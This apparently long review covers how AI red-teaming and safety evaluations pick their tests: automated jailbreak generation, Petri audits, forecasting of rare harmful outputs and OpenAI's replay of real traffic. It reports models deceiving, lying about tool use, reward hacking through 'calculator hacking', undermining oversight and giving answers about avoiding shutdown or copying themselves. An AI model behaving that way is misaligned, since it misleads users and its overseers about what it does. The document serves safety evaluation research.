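The researchers used five texts that organisations had given to human testers. Anthropic had asked its testers for harmful replies in general, Meta for offensive language, and KAIST, a South Korean university, for stereotypes. Gray Swan's text came from a cybersecurity exercise, and the UK AI Security Institute's came from a competition to attack AI agents.

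A language model rewrote each text for three domains of harm (autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions in total. The low level named only the domain, the medium level named one part of it, and the high level added a specific request.

GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, did the rewriting and wrote 100 attack prompts from each version. These prompts rarely worked as written, so the researchers refined them with PAIR, an existing method in which the attacker revises a prompt after seeing the reply and a score. They ran 22,500 attacks against five open-weight models, including GLM-4.7-Flash itself. Technical failures left 20,812 usable results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each reply from 1 to 10, and a rating of 6 or more counted as a success.

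| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Low detail | 18.3% |
| Medium detail | 16.1% |
| High detail | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The level of detail made little difference on average, but its effect varied by domain:

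| Domain | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Loss of control over one's decisions or work: 19.2% | Misuse of copyright and other intellectual property: 18.9% | Reproducing a long passage from a novel: 15.3% |
| Physical | Injury or damage to property: 14.6% | Loss of life: 13.1% | Making a named poison: 12.5% |
| Psychological | Damage to mental health: 20.7% | Self-harm: 16.0% | A request about a method of self-harm: 22.7% |

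The subject changes along with the level of detail. In the autonomy row, it goes from control over one's own decisions to copyright. Some of the variation therefore probably comes from what the attacker was asking for, rather than from how precisely the instructions described it.

This matters most for GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models. Attacks about physical harm succeeded against it 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the domain, but about 5% of the time when they named loss of life or the poison. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a grave harm triggers refusals that broader requests avoid. The broader requests may also have been milder. In the published samples, the low-detail version of Anthropic's text produced prompts about a chemical weapon, a burglary and vandalism, while all six samples from the two more detailed versions were about bombs or incendiary devices.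 A model could reasonably be more willing to write a story about vandalism than to explain how to build a bomb.

The differences between levels of detail are also less certain than they might seem from the number of attacks. Each version produced about 460 usable results, and the analysis adjusts for the template, domain and target model but not for the individual version. If a correlation of only 0.01 remained between results from the same version, the 20,812 results would be equivalent to about 3,700 independent ones (by the formula in the first section), and the gap between 18.3% and 16.1% could easily be chance.

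### The choice of harm against the choice of model

The researchers used odds to compare the influence of the harm domain with that of the target model. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a success rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25. A typical shift in harm domain multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical shift in target model multiplied them by about 1.31. From a starting success rate of 17%, the first shift would raise the rate to about 20% and the second to about 21%.

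Feffer and colleagues conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model it tests. But a typical shift here means one standard deviation, estimated from only three domains and five models, so neither figure is precise. The choice of focus and the choice of model mattered about equally only because the five open-weight models were similarly easy to attack. When the researchers added a well-defended commercial model, which they don't name, the figure for the choice of model rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. From the same 17%, a shift of that size would raise the success rate to 54% or lower it to 3.5%.

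The four properties in the first table (detail, length, examples and definitions) explained about 6% of the variation in whether attacks succeeded. Adding the template, domain and target model raised this to about 10%. Low percentages are common when predicting individual successes and failures, and they don't rule out sizeable differences. For instance, the versions with examples produced about 50% more successes than those without, although it is less clear that the examples caused the difference.

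### Examples, definitions and the templates they came from

The researchers assigned the domain and level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the original texts. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's texts had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's had definitions of harm. The comparisons for examples and for definitions are therefore each between two templates and the other three, however many attacks they produced.

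The UK institute's text is in both groups. If the templates contributed equal numbers of results, the two comparisons together imply that Anthropic's versions succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than Meta's. Examples might explain that gap, but so might other features. Meta told its testers to avoid openly offensive wording and keep messages to 30 words or fewer, and at least one rewritten version kept similar rules. Those rules could easily have led to weaker attacks.

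The researchers also repeated the experiment with a stronger attacker. With the adjustment for differences between templates, the evidence for an effect of definitions was weak and the evidence for examples was borderline. Both effects became clear when the researchers removed the adjustment. They removed it because the templates overlap too closely with these two features for the analysis to separate them. Because of that overlap, the analysis without the adjustment can't rule out that some other difference between the templates caused the effects.

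A better test would take one text and add or remove only the examples. A separate test should vary only the length, because KAIST's original text had 73 words and the UK institute's had 373.

### Is coverage a design decision?

Feffer and colleagues argue that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for. They are right about certification, but it doesn't take an experiment to show this. In the first section's example, category E gets no probes, so it has no chance of being detected.

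The experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they covered. An attacker who succeeded 10% of the time across ten kinds of harm would have a lower success rate than one who succeeded 30% of the time with a single kind, despite covering more. The success rate also doesn't reflect severity. One reply that counted as a success copied an existing brand's name and logo for a new energy drink, and another described how to extract a deadly poison.

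The published prompts are better evidence for the claim than the success rates. Both sets of instructions named the same risks, but they led the attacker to different situations. Gray Swan's text was written for people who test computer systems, and its physical-harm versions produced prompts about roof access, smart locks and an electrical room. Meta's text was written for conversations with a chatbot, and its physical-harm versions produced messages from people who were angry or in distress.

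But the attacker also wrote off-topic prompts. Instructions about reproducing a novel led to two prompts about making illegal drugs, and one of the broad autonomy versions led to a question about climate change. Instructions clearly influence what a generator tests but don't fully determine it. The samples are small, usually three prompts per version, and the researchers don't explain how they chose them.

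Someone could test the claim directly by sorting all 4,500 starting prompts against an outside list of harms and counting how many kinds each version produced. This should be feasible because the researchers plan to share the attacks and replies on request with other researchers and the affected developers' safety teams. Their recommendation that testers publish their instructions, or at least describe them on the 13 dimensions, is sensible even if the exact effects are uncertain.

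### Petri: people write the opening, AI agents do the rest

In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) argue, mainly from experience with content moderation, that large-scale automation relies on broad attack strategies chosen in advance and loses the context needed to judge problems such as misinformation and bias. Newer tools partly avoid this problem because an AI agent can adapt each test as it runs, but a person still decides where it starts.

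Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, works this way. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

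Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes a process that begins with a person writing a scenario, called a seed, which may be a single paragraph. One built-in seed tests whether a model flatters and agrees with a user who is having a manic episode. An AI auditor invents the user, writes the background instructions and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try something else. An AI judge then scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on each of 38 built-in dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy. One dimension covers anything "concretely concerning or dangerous", so the judge can record an unexpected problem, but only if a seed has led the conversation to it.

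Petri's first release had 111 seeds, and Anthropic reported that they drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing and help with misuse across 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 in January, for a total of 181. The new topics included collusion between AI agents, conflicts between professional duties and ethics, private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing, and access to another model without safety limits. Meridian Labs says version 3 has "over 170" seeds, and its change log lists no new ones up to version 3.0.9.

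Anthropic recommends that seed writers brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, safety research and conversations with colleagues. They should then test their drafts on a few models, including older ones because those misbehave more readily, and remove drafts that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative. This filter saves effort, but it could remove a good scenario for a failure that is rare or that only future models will show. Anthropic also recommends thinking about future models while brainstorming, which reduces that risk if the resulting drafts survive the filter.

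The mix of seeds also affects the scores. If ten of 181 seeds give a model a chance to deceive a user, and it does so in five, its deception rate is 2.8%. With ten more such seeds, and deception again in half of them, the rate rises to 5.2%, though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic acknowledges that the share of seeds that could bring out any given behaviour is "largely arbitrary", and advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

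Anthropic ran each seed only twice per model, once with each of two auditors. A failure that occurs in 1 in 100 runs of a suitable seed would have about a 2% chance of appearing. Petri therefore covers many situations but tests each one lightly. Version 3 of Petri also works with Bloom, a tool for studying a single behaviour in more depth.

### What the built-in scenarios may leave out

Prandi and colleagues compared older benchmarks with an independent list of risks, but nobody appears to have done the same for Petri's seeds. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes another auditing tool, notes that Petri tests hypotheses that researchers specify. Comparing the built-in seeds with the EU's 22 items would at least show which of those items they don't cover.

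The seeds may cover coding agents thinly. To test these agents, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) used the 12 of 181 seeds that fitted them best, plus 12 rewordings of those seeds. Other seeds might have worked too, but 12 scenarios are few for such a common use of AI, and the rewordings don't add new situations.

Realism is another limit. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that an auditor has to build a plausible environment from scratch, which can produce contrived situations and clues that the model is being tested. The paper's audits start from real coding sessions instead.

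### The same model with different auditors

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested how Petri's results change with the material given to the auditor. They studied three behaviours in coding tasks: following harmful instructions, supporting a user's bad idea, and reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers ran 20 audits for each combination of behaviour, models and material, and averaged the scores of three AI judges.

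In one set of audits, they gave the auditor a real software project as inspiration. In another, they gave it records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. These are the average reward-hacking scores for Grok 4.5, where 10 is the worst:

| Auditor | No extra material | Software project | Benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

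The same model could therefore look almost harmless or very prone to cheating. Most of the increase may have come from the short summary of the benchmark that accompanied the records, because the researchers saw most of the effect when they supplied only the summary. The summary probably gave the auditor a better idea of how to set up an impossible task.

Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, and the records made no difference when Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking. For that test, they also replaced the single software project with the other team's library of projects, which lowered scores for three of the four pairs of models. Real software may have made the situation more realistic, or it may have limited what the auditor could invent. If realism was the reason, the lower score better indicates how the tested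 model behaves in ordinary use, while the higher one shows what it can be led to do.

An auditor can also leave a gap by refusing to run a test. In the audits of harmful instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked requests as a possible cybersecurity risk unless the auditor had the software project, so Slater and colleagues had to leave that auditor out of their analysis of this behaviour.

The researchers had also hoped to study more elaborate behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, but dropped them because they rarely occurred in pilot tests. That was reasonable for a study comparing how often auditors bring out a behaviour, but a developer who chose safety tests the same way would stop looking for failures because they are rare.

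## Failures too rare for the test budget: forecasting and replaying real use

A failure that occurs once in a million uses has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 probes. It would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. By the formula in the first section, a tester would need about three million probes for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Researchers have tried to close this gap by estimating the chance of failures that never appear in a test, and by rerunning large samples of real conversations with a new model before its release.

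### Measuring how close each query came to failing

A test normally records only whether a reply was harmful. But a language model's replies are partly random, so the same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the chance that a query gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and another with 1 in a billion can both get refusals in a test.

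Their method uses that difference:

1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the kind of use to be forecast.
2. Measure each query's elicitation probability, *p*.
3. Convert it to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
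5. Extend the line. For the top 1 in *n* queries, *S* is 1/*n*, so *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting back gives *p* = e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line on this scale.

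In practice, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose that the top 1 in 100 queries in a sample of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the top 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000. On a base-10 scale, −log *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Two points are enough for an illustration with invented numbers:

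| Query | −log₁₀ *p* | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% (forecast) |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce a failure about once every 50 tries.

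The overall risk can be high even if no single query is likely to elicit a failure. If 100,000 queries each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting one, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 500,000 queries.

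To save computing power, the researchers in most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. They could calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, without generating thousands of replies. They compared their method, which fits a line to the highest scores, with one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

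| Forecast | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among all the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

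A smaller experiment came closer to the real question by generating replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them for useful instructions. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but some of the highest probabilities were above 50%, which leaves little room for a large error on this scale.

The researchers also studied failures that occur without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 sets of background instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. When no set of instructions in the test sample pushed that chance above 50%, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. Developers would most need a forecast in these cases, but the method's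 advantage was modest.

Forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. Jones and colleagues considered a choice between a cheap attack generator and a better one costing 10 to 100 times as much per query. In 223 comparisons, the forecasts correctly identified which generator would find the more effective attack 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

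The forecasts depend on drawing test queries from the same distribution as real use. The experiments met that condition because the researchers drew both sets of queries from one pool. If a developer correctly forecasts a failure rate of one in a million, and then one user in 10,000 adopts a new attack that works half the time, the real rate rises to about one in 20,000, 50 times the forecast.

How far the method extrapolates also matters. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, small enough to run as tests themselves. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries because that requires only a somewhat longer line on a logarithmic chart. They may be right, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far, and ten points are not much to extrapolate from.

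### Estimating a failure without finding one

A few months earlier, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had studied much smaller probabilities in much smaller models. The "failure" was a model predicting a particular word or word fragment after a random piece of text. Wu and Hilton chose targets with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With that few runs, random sampling would usually not produce the target even once.

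One family of methods, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the target output likely, tests more of those, and corrects the estimate for their overrepresentation. The other, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and records its activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. It then estimates how often those numbers would reach values that produce the target output.

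The more successful version of activation extrapolation splits each set of activations into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the target, and the tester never has to find an input that produces it.

Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, and both families beat random sampling. But importance sampling needs examples of the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that scrambles its input with a cryptographic function. Finding an input that gives a particular output would be practically impossible, but anyone could estimate that output's probability by treating the scrambled result as random. A method that works without examples would be valuable for failures that no tester knows how to trigger.

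The pairing step treats the two parts as independent, although the method only ensures that they are uncorrelated. If they never take extreme values together in reality, the artificial combinations will include cases that can't occur. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies this as a source of bias.

The experiments also bear little resemblance to the failures developers worry about. The models had at most four layers, and the inputs were strings of independently drawn words. The output was a single word fragment, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong files does so through a long series of decisions.

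### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

Jones and colleagues mostly used a fixed sentence because measuring the chance of any harmful answer would have taken too many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number needed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

They first showed how much a test can miss by checking only one reply per request. They sent five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, without using any trick to get around the models' safety training. When they checked only the most likely reply, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. The lowest figure among the five models was 18%.

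To estimate such probabilities with fewer replies, the researchers adjust the model's activations to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers more often. They sample *k* replies from the copy and give each one a weight, which is its probability under the original model, *P*(*x*), divided by its probability under the copy, *Q*(*x*):

estimated risk = (1/*k*) × the sum of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) over the harmful replies

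Suppose the original gives a particular harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the copy gives it 1 time in 10. In 500 replies from the copy, it appears about 50 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 5%.

In the experiments, the estimates generally matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But if the copy mostly gives one kind of harmful answer and the original would give another, a small sample could miss the original's failures. The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. Developers are better placed to use it, and they have reason to, because a hijack that works this rarely would fall far short of the 50% success rate in OpenAI's bounty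 rules.

Angell and colleagues then asked another model to reword 309 of the requests, 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A tester who writes only one version of each request could therefore call a model safe because of how the requests happened to be worded.

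The researchers used estimates from 30% of the rewordings to accurately forecast the worst case in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result is good evidence that the method can predict the effect of new wording, but not that it can do so for new subjects.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

A developer with millions of users already has a sample of what people ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI uses that sample. Three of the same researchers wrote about "production evaluations" in December 2025, and the newer paper refines their list of misaligned behaviours.

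OpenAI draws random user messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, with identifying information removed. It keeps each conversation up to that message, discards the old model's reply and has the new model write another. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed. Researchers then set a fixed scoring procedure for each known kind and count how often it occurs, to forecast how common it will be after release. Once the model is released, they run the same procedure on real traffic to see whether the forecasts were right.

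With this selection rule, testers don't have to imagine a harm before choosing a probe. Each topic gets probes in proportion to its share of past use, so testers may find problems in ordinary situations that nobody would have listed in advance. But as with Arena, rare topics get few probes, however serious they are.

The sample includes only users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excludes business accounts, outside software that calls the model, conversations with attached files and temporary chats. People may well choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so these omissions could matter.

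Replay largely avoids the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. For ordinary evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

### How well replay predicted behaviour after release

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median forecasting error as a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

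These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast from replay | Rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
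| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers compared replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the categories both methods covered, there were 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of them, and the challenging prompts predicted the direction of seven. OpenAI had already warned that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

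For extremism, for example, none of the four models failed on the challenging prompts, so that test showed no change. In real use, the failure rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5 to 2.0 for GPT-5.1, fell to just under 1 for GPT-5.2 and rose to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Replay correctly predicted the direction of all three changes.

For GPT-5.4, replay did only about as well as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was more accurate in eight. That is encouraging because developers most want to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

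The timing also makes the evidence a little weaker than a true advance forecast would be. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and revised them on April 20, after the release. By then they had improved the replay software but had not yet looked at the results.

The worst forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Better engineering could therefore make the forecasts much more accurate, at least while people keep using the models in much the same way.

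### What past traffic leaves out

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so a one-in-a-million failure is still too rare to measure. An unknown kind of failure must be more common to be discovered. For GPT-5.4, the researchers aimed to rule out new misaligned behaviour above a rate of about one in 35,000, assuming the audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations.

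Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations where trouble seems likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. Suppose a failure occurs only within a particular 1% of conversations, in one of every 100,000 of those, or one in ten million overall. Replaying 100,000 conversations from that 1% has a 63% chance of producing the failure at least once, compared with 1% for 100,000 conversations chosen at random. OpenAI has described a method, LASER, that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. But a person or program still has to decide where trouble is likely, so the original problem of choosing what to test remains.

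Old conversations can't represent uses that don't exist yet. If a new model is the first that can control a user's bank account, the logs contain no requests to do so. The logs do include past attackers, but an attacker who studies the new model will try something else. Replay also regenerates only one reply, so it can't show how a user and a new model influence each other over weeks. However, early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

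Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model tried to tell real sessions from imitations and mistook the imitation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Before the imitating model had these aids, the rate was 11.6%. OpenAI has since used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation of GPT-6 Astra. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

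Outsiders can't see OpenAI's logs, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in their place. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with the public data and 1.75 with recent private data. That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old. But for the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

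Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of these conversations to compare models from four companies. Their ranking agreed with published results from Petri on 53 of 55 pairs of models, though Petri's scenarios target deception, sabotage and other grave failures. They don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal something general about a model's safety or because common faults account for most of Petri's overall score. If the second explanation is right, a good score would be weak evidence about the rare failures Petri was built to find.

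### The failure OpenAI found after releasing GPT-5.1

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which used its web browser to do calculations while behaving as though it had searched for information. OpenAI's researchers later named this behavior calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking, where a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers intended. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

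They write that an audit of replayed conversations "would have surfaced" calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, which implies that the tests OpenAI ran at the time did not. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's results, so rarity was not the reason the tests missed it. Like category E in the first section, it was not yet a category anyone tracked.

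When the researchers later replayed older conversations with GPT-5.1, the automated audit found the behaviour. The older model did not need to have shown it, because GPT-5.1 wrote the new replies. Even with the WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed the behaviour at a rate similar to that in real use. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence of what the audit can detect, since they tested the audit after the fact on a single, fairly common behaviour.

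Once OpenAI knew to look for calculator hacking, it could count the behaviour in later models, but forecasting it remained difficult. The behaviour occurred 11 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted a fall to 1.7, but the rate after release was 35.2.

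## The four ways of choosing compared, and how to divide a budget among them

Replayed conversations sample what people already do with a model. To test anything else, a developer has to choose probes by vote, expert judgment, price or algorithm.

| Selection rule | Who chooses | What it rewards | What gets most attention | What it leaves out | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
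| Popular vote | Site users or paid participants | Topics people often raise, and harms they recognise as harms | Programming on Arena; high-stakes cases and unanimous groups in the bias vote | Bias that fits a familiar stereotype, minority concerns, rare grave harms | Fair: Arena's logs are large, but the bias vote ran once, with 52.9% agreement between voters |
| Expert curation | Developers and the specialists they invite | Clear scoring rules, and sometimes difficulty | Known risks with known triggers | Surprises, and harms outside the experts' training or the developer's priorities | Good for public benchmarks, weak for private red teams |
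| Bounty program | The company sets scope and prices; testers choose within them | Flaws that testers can reproduce and the company can fix | Data access, hijacked agents, methods that unlock many dangerous answers | Hallucination, discrimination, rare failures | Good for the written rules, weak for what testers actually try |
| Automated generation | People set the goals; a model writes the probes | Successful attacks | Variations on approaches that already work | Goals nobody supplied, and approaches the attacker dropped in training | Good for small models, thin for the largest |

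The firmest evidence concerns documents, because anyone can repeat Prandi and colleagues' count of benchmark questions or Piao and colleagues' count of bounty rules. It is much harder to check what a private red team tried before it found something.

In nearly all these cases, a few people set the main limits before testing began. Alexander and colleagues picked the three characteristics that voters saw, companies wrote the bounty scopes, and OpenAI's staff picked GPT-Red's scenarios. Arena is the main exception because its users can type anything, though their habits still limit what they try. Changing the selection rule therefore affects how testers divide their effort among the items on a list more than it affects which items are included.

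The rules also differ in how fast they take up a new risk. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model through its answers. According to Piao and colleagues, no vendor said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, though some vendors might have accepted a report earlier without saying so. An attack generator can take up a new goal as soon as someone writes it down, and the UK's AI Security Institute built a new test around a recent incident.

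### People and programs on the same 30 challenges

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated work on the same targets. They analysed 214,271 attack attempts that 1,674 people made between February 2024 and March 2025 on Crucible, a practice site run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. Each of the 30 challenges set one goal, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden string or a database assistant to show a protected table. People could type their attempts into a chat window or write a program to send them.

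The researchers had to infer who had used a program. They grouped attempts into sessions, then labelled the sessions using simple rules, a trained classifier and two language models. Under the simple rules, a session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 attempts or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer attempts in total. They then checked whether each person ever solved each challenge.

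| Approach | Person–challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and manual work | 187 | 63.1% |

Automation had the higher success rate on 25 of the 30 challenges. Manual work did better on the other five, which included extracting protected information, getting past a limit on reply length and reaching a protected database. These exceptions rest on very few automated attempts. Judging by the percentages, four people used automation on the database challenge and one of them (25%) succeeded, compared with 41% of those working by hand.

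Speed is the better evidence for using people. The median manual solution took 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for the median automated one. One person got the hidden string on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle, while a program working on a different challenge needed 614 attempts.

Mulla and colleagues suggest that people do well on problems that need a creative leap, and programs on those that need systematic search. Their timings don't fully fit this, because people were 6.7 times faster on a challenge that the researchers class as systematic search. The researchers also acknowledge that people don't write programs for problems they can solve by hand in five minutes, so easy problems lower the manual times.

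The number of attempts may explain much of the difference in success. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. If every attempt had the same 1% chance of success, a session of 8 attempts would succeed at least once 8% of the time, and a session of 472 would do so 99% of the time. The mix of challenges seems to explain little. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by how many people automated it gives about 48%, almost the same as the original figure. But people who write programs may also be more experienced or more determined.

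The study is good evidence that persistent automated attacks reach a set goal more often than brief manual ones. It can't show which approach finds a wider range of failures, because each challenge had only one goal. The same limit applies to GPT-Red's 84% success rate, compared with 13% for people, because OpenAI had fixed the scenarios in advance.

### Searching a list and adding to it

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that such results are not a reason to replace human testers. Gaikwad wants evaluators to report separately how efficiently a method searches a given list of harms and how fast it finds harms that nobody had listed. Cryptography offers a precedent. For years, academics judged systems by their mathematics, but a 1993 survey of cash machine fraud traced almost all of it to faulty implementation and human procedures.

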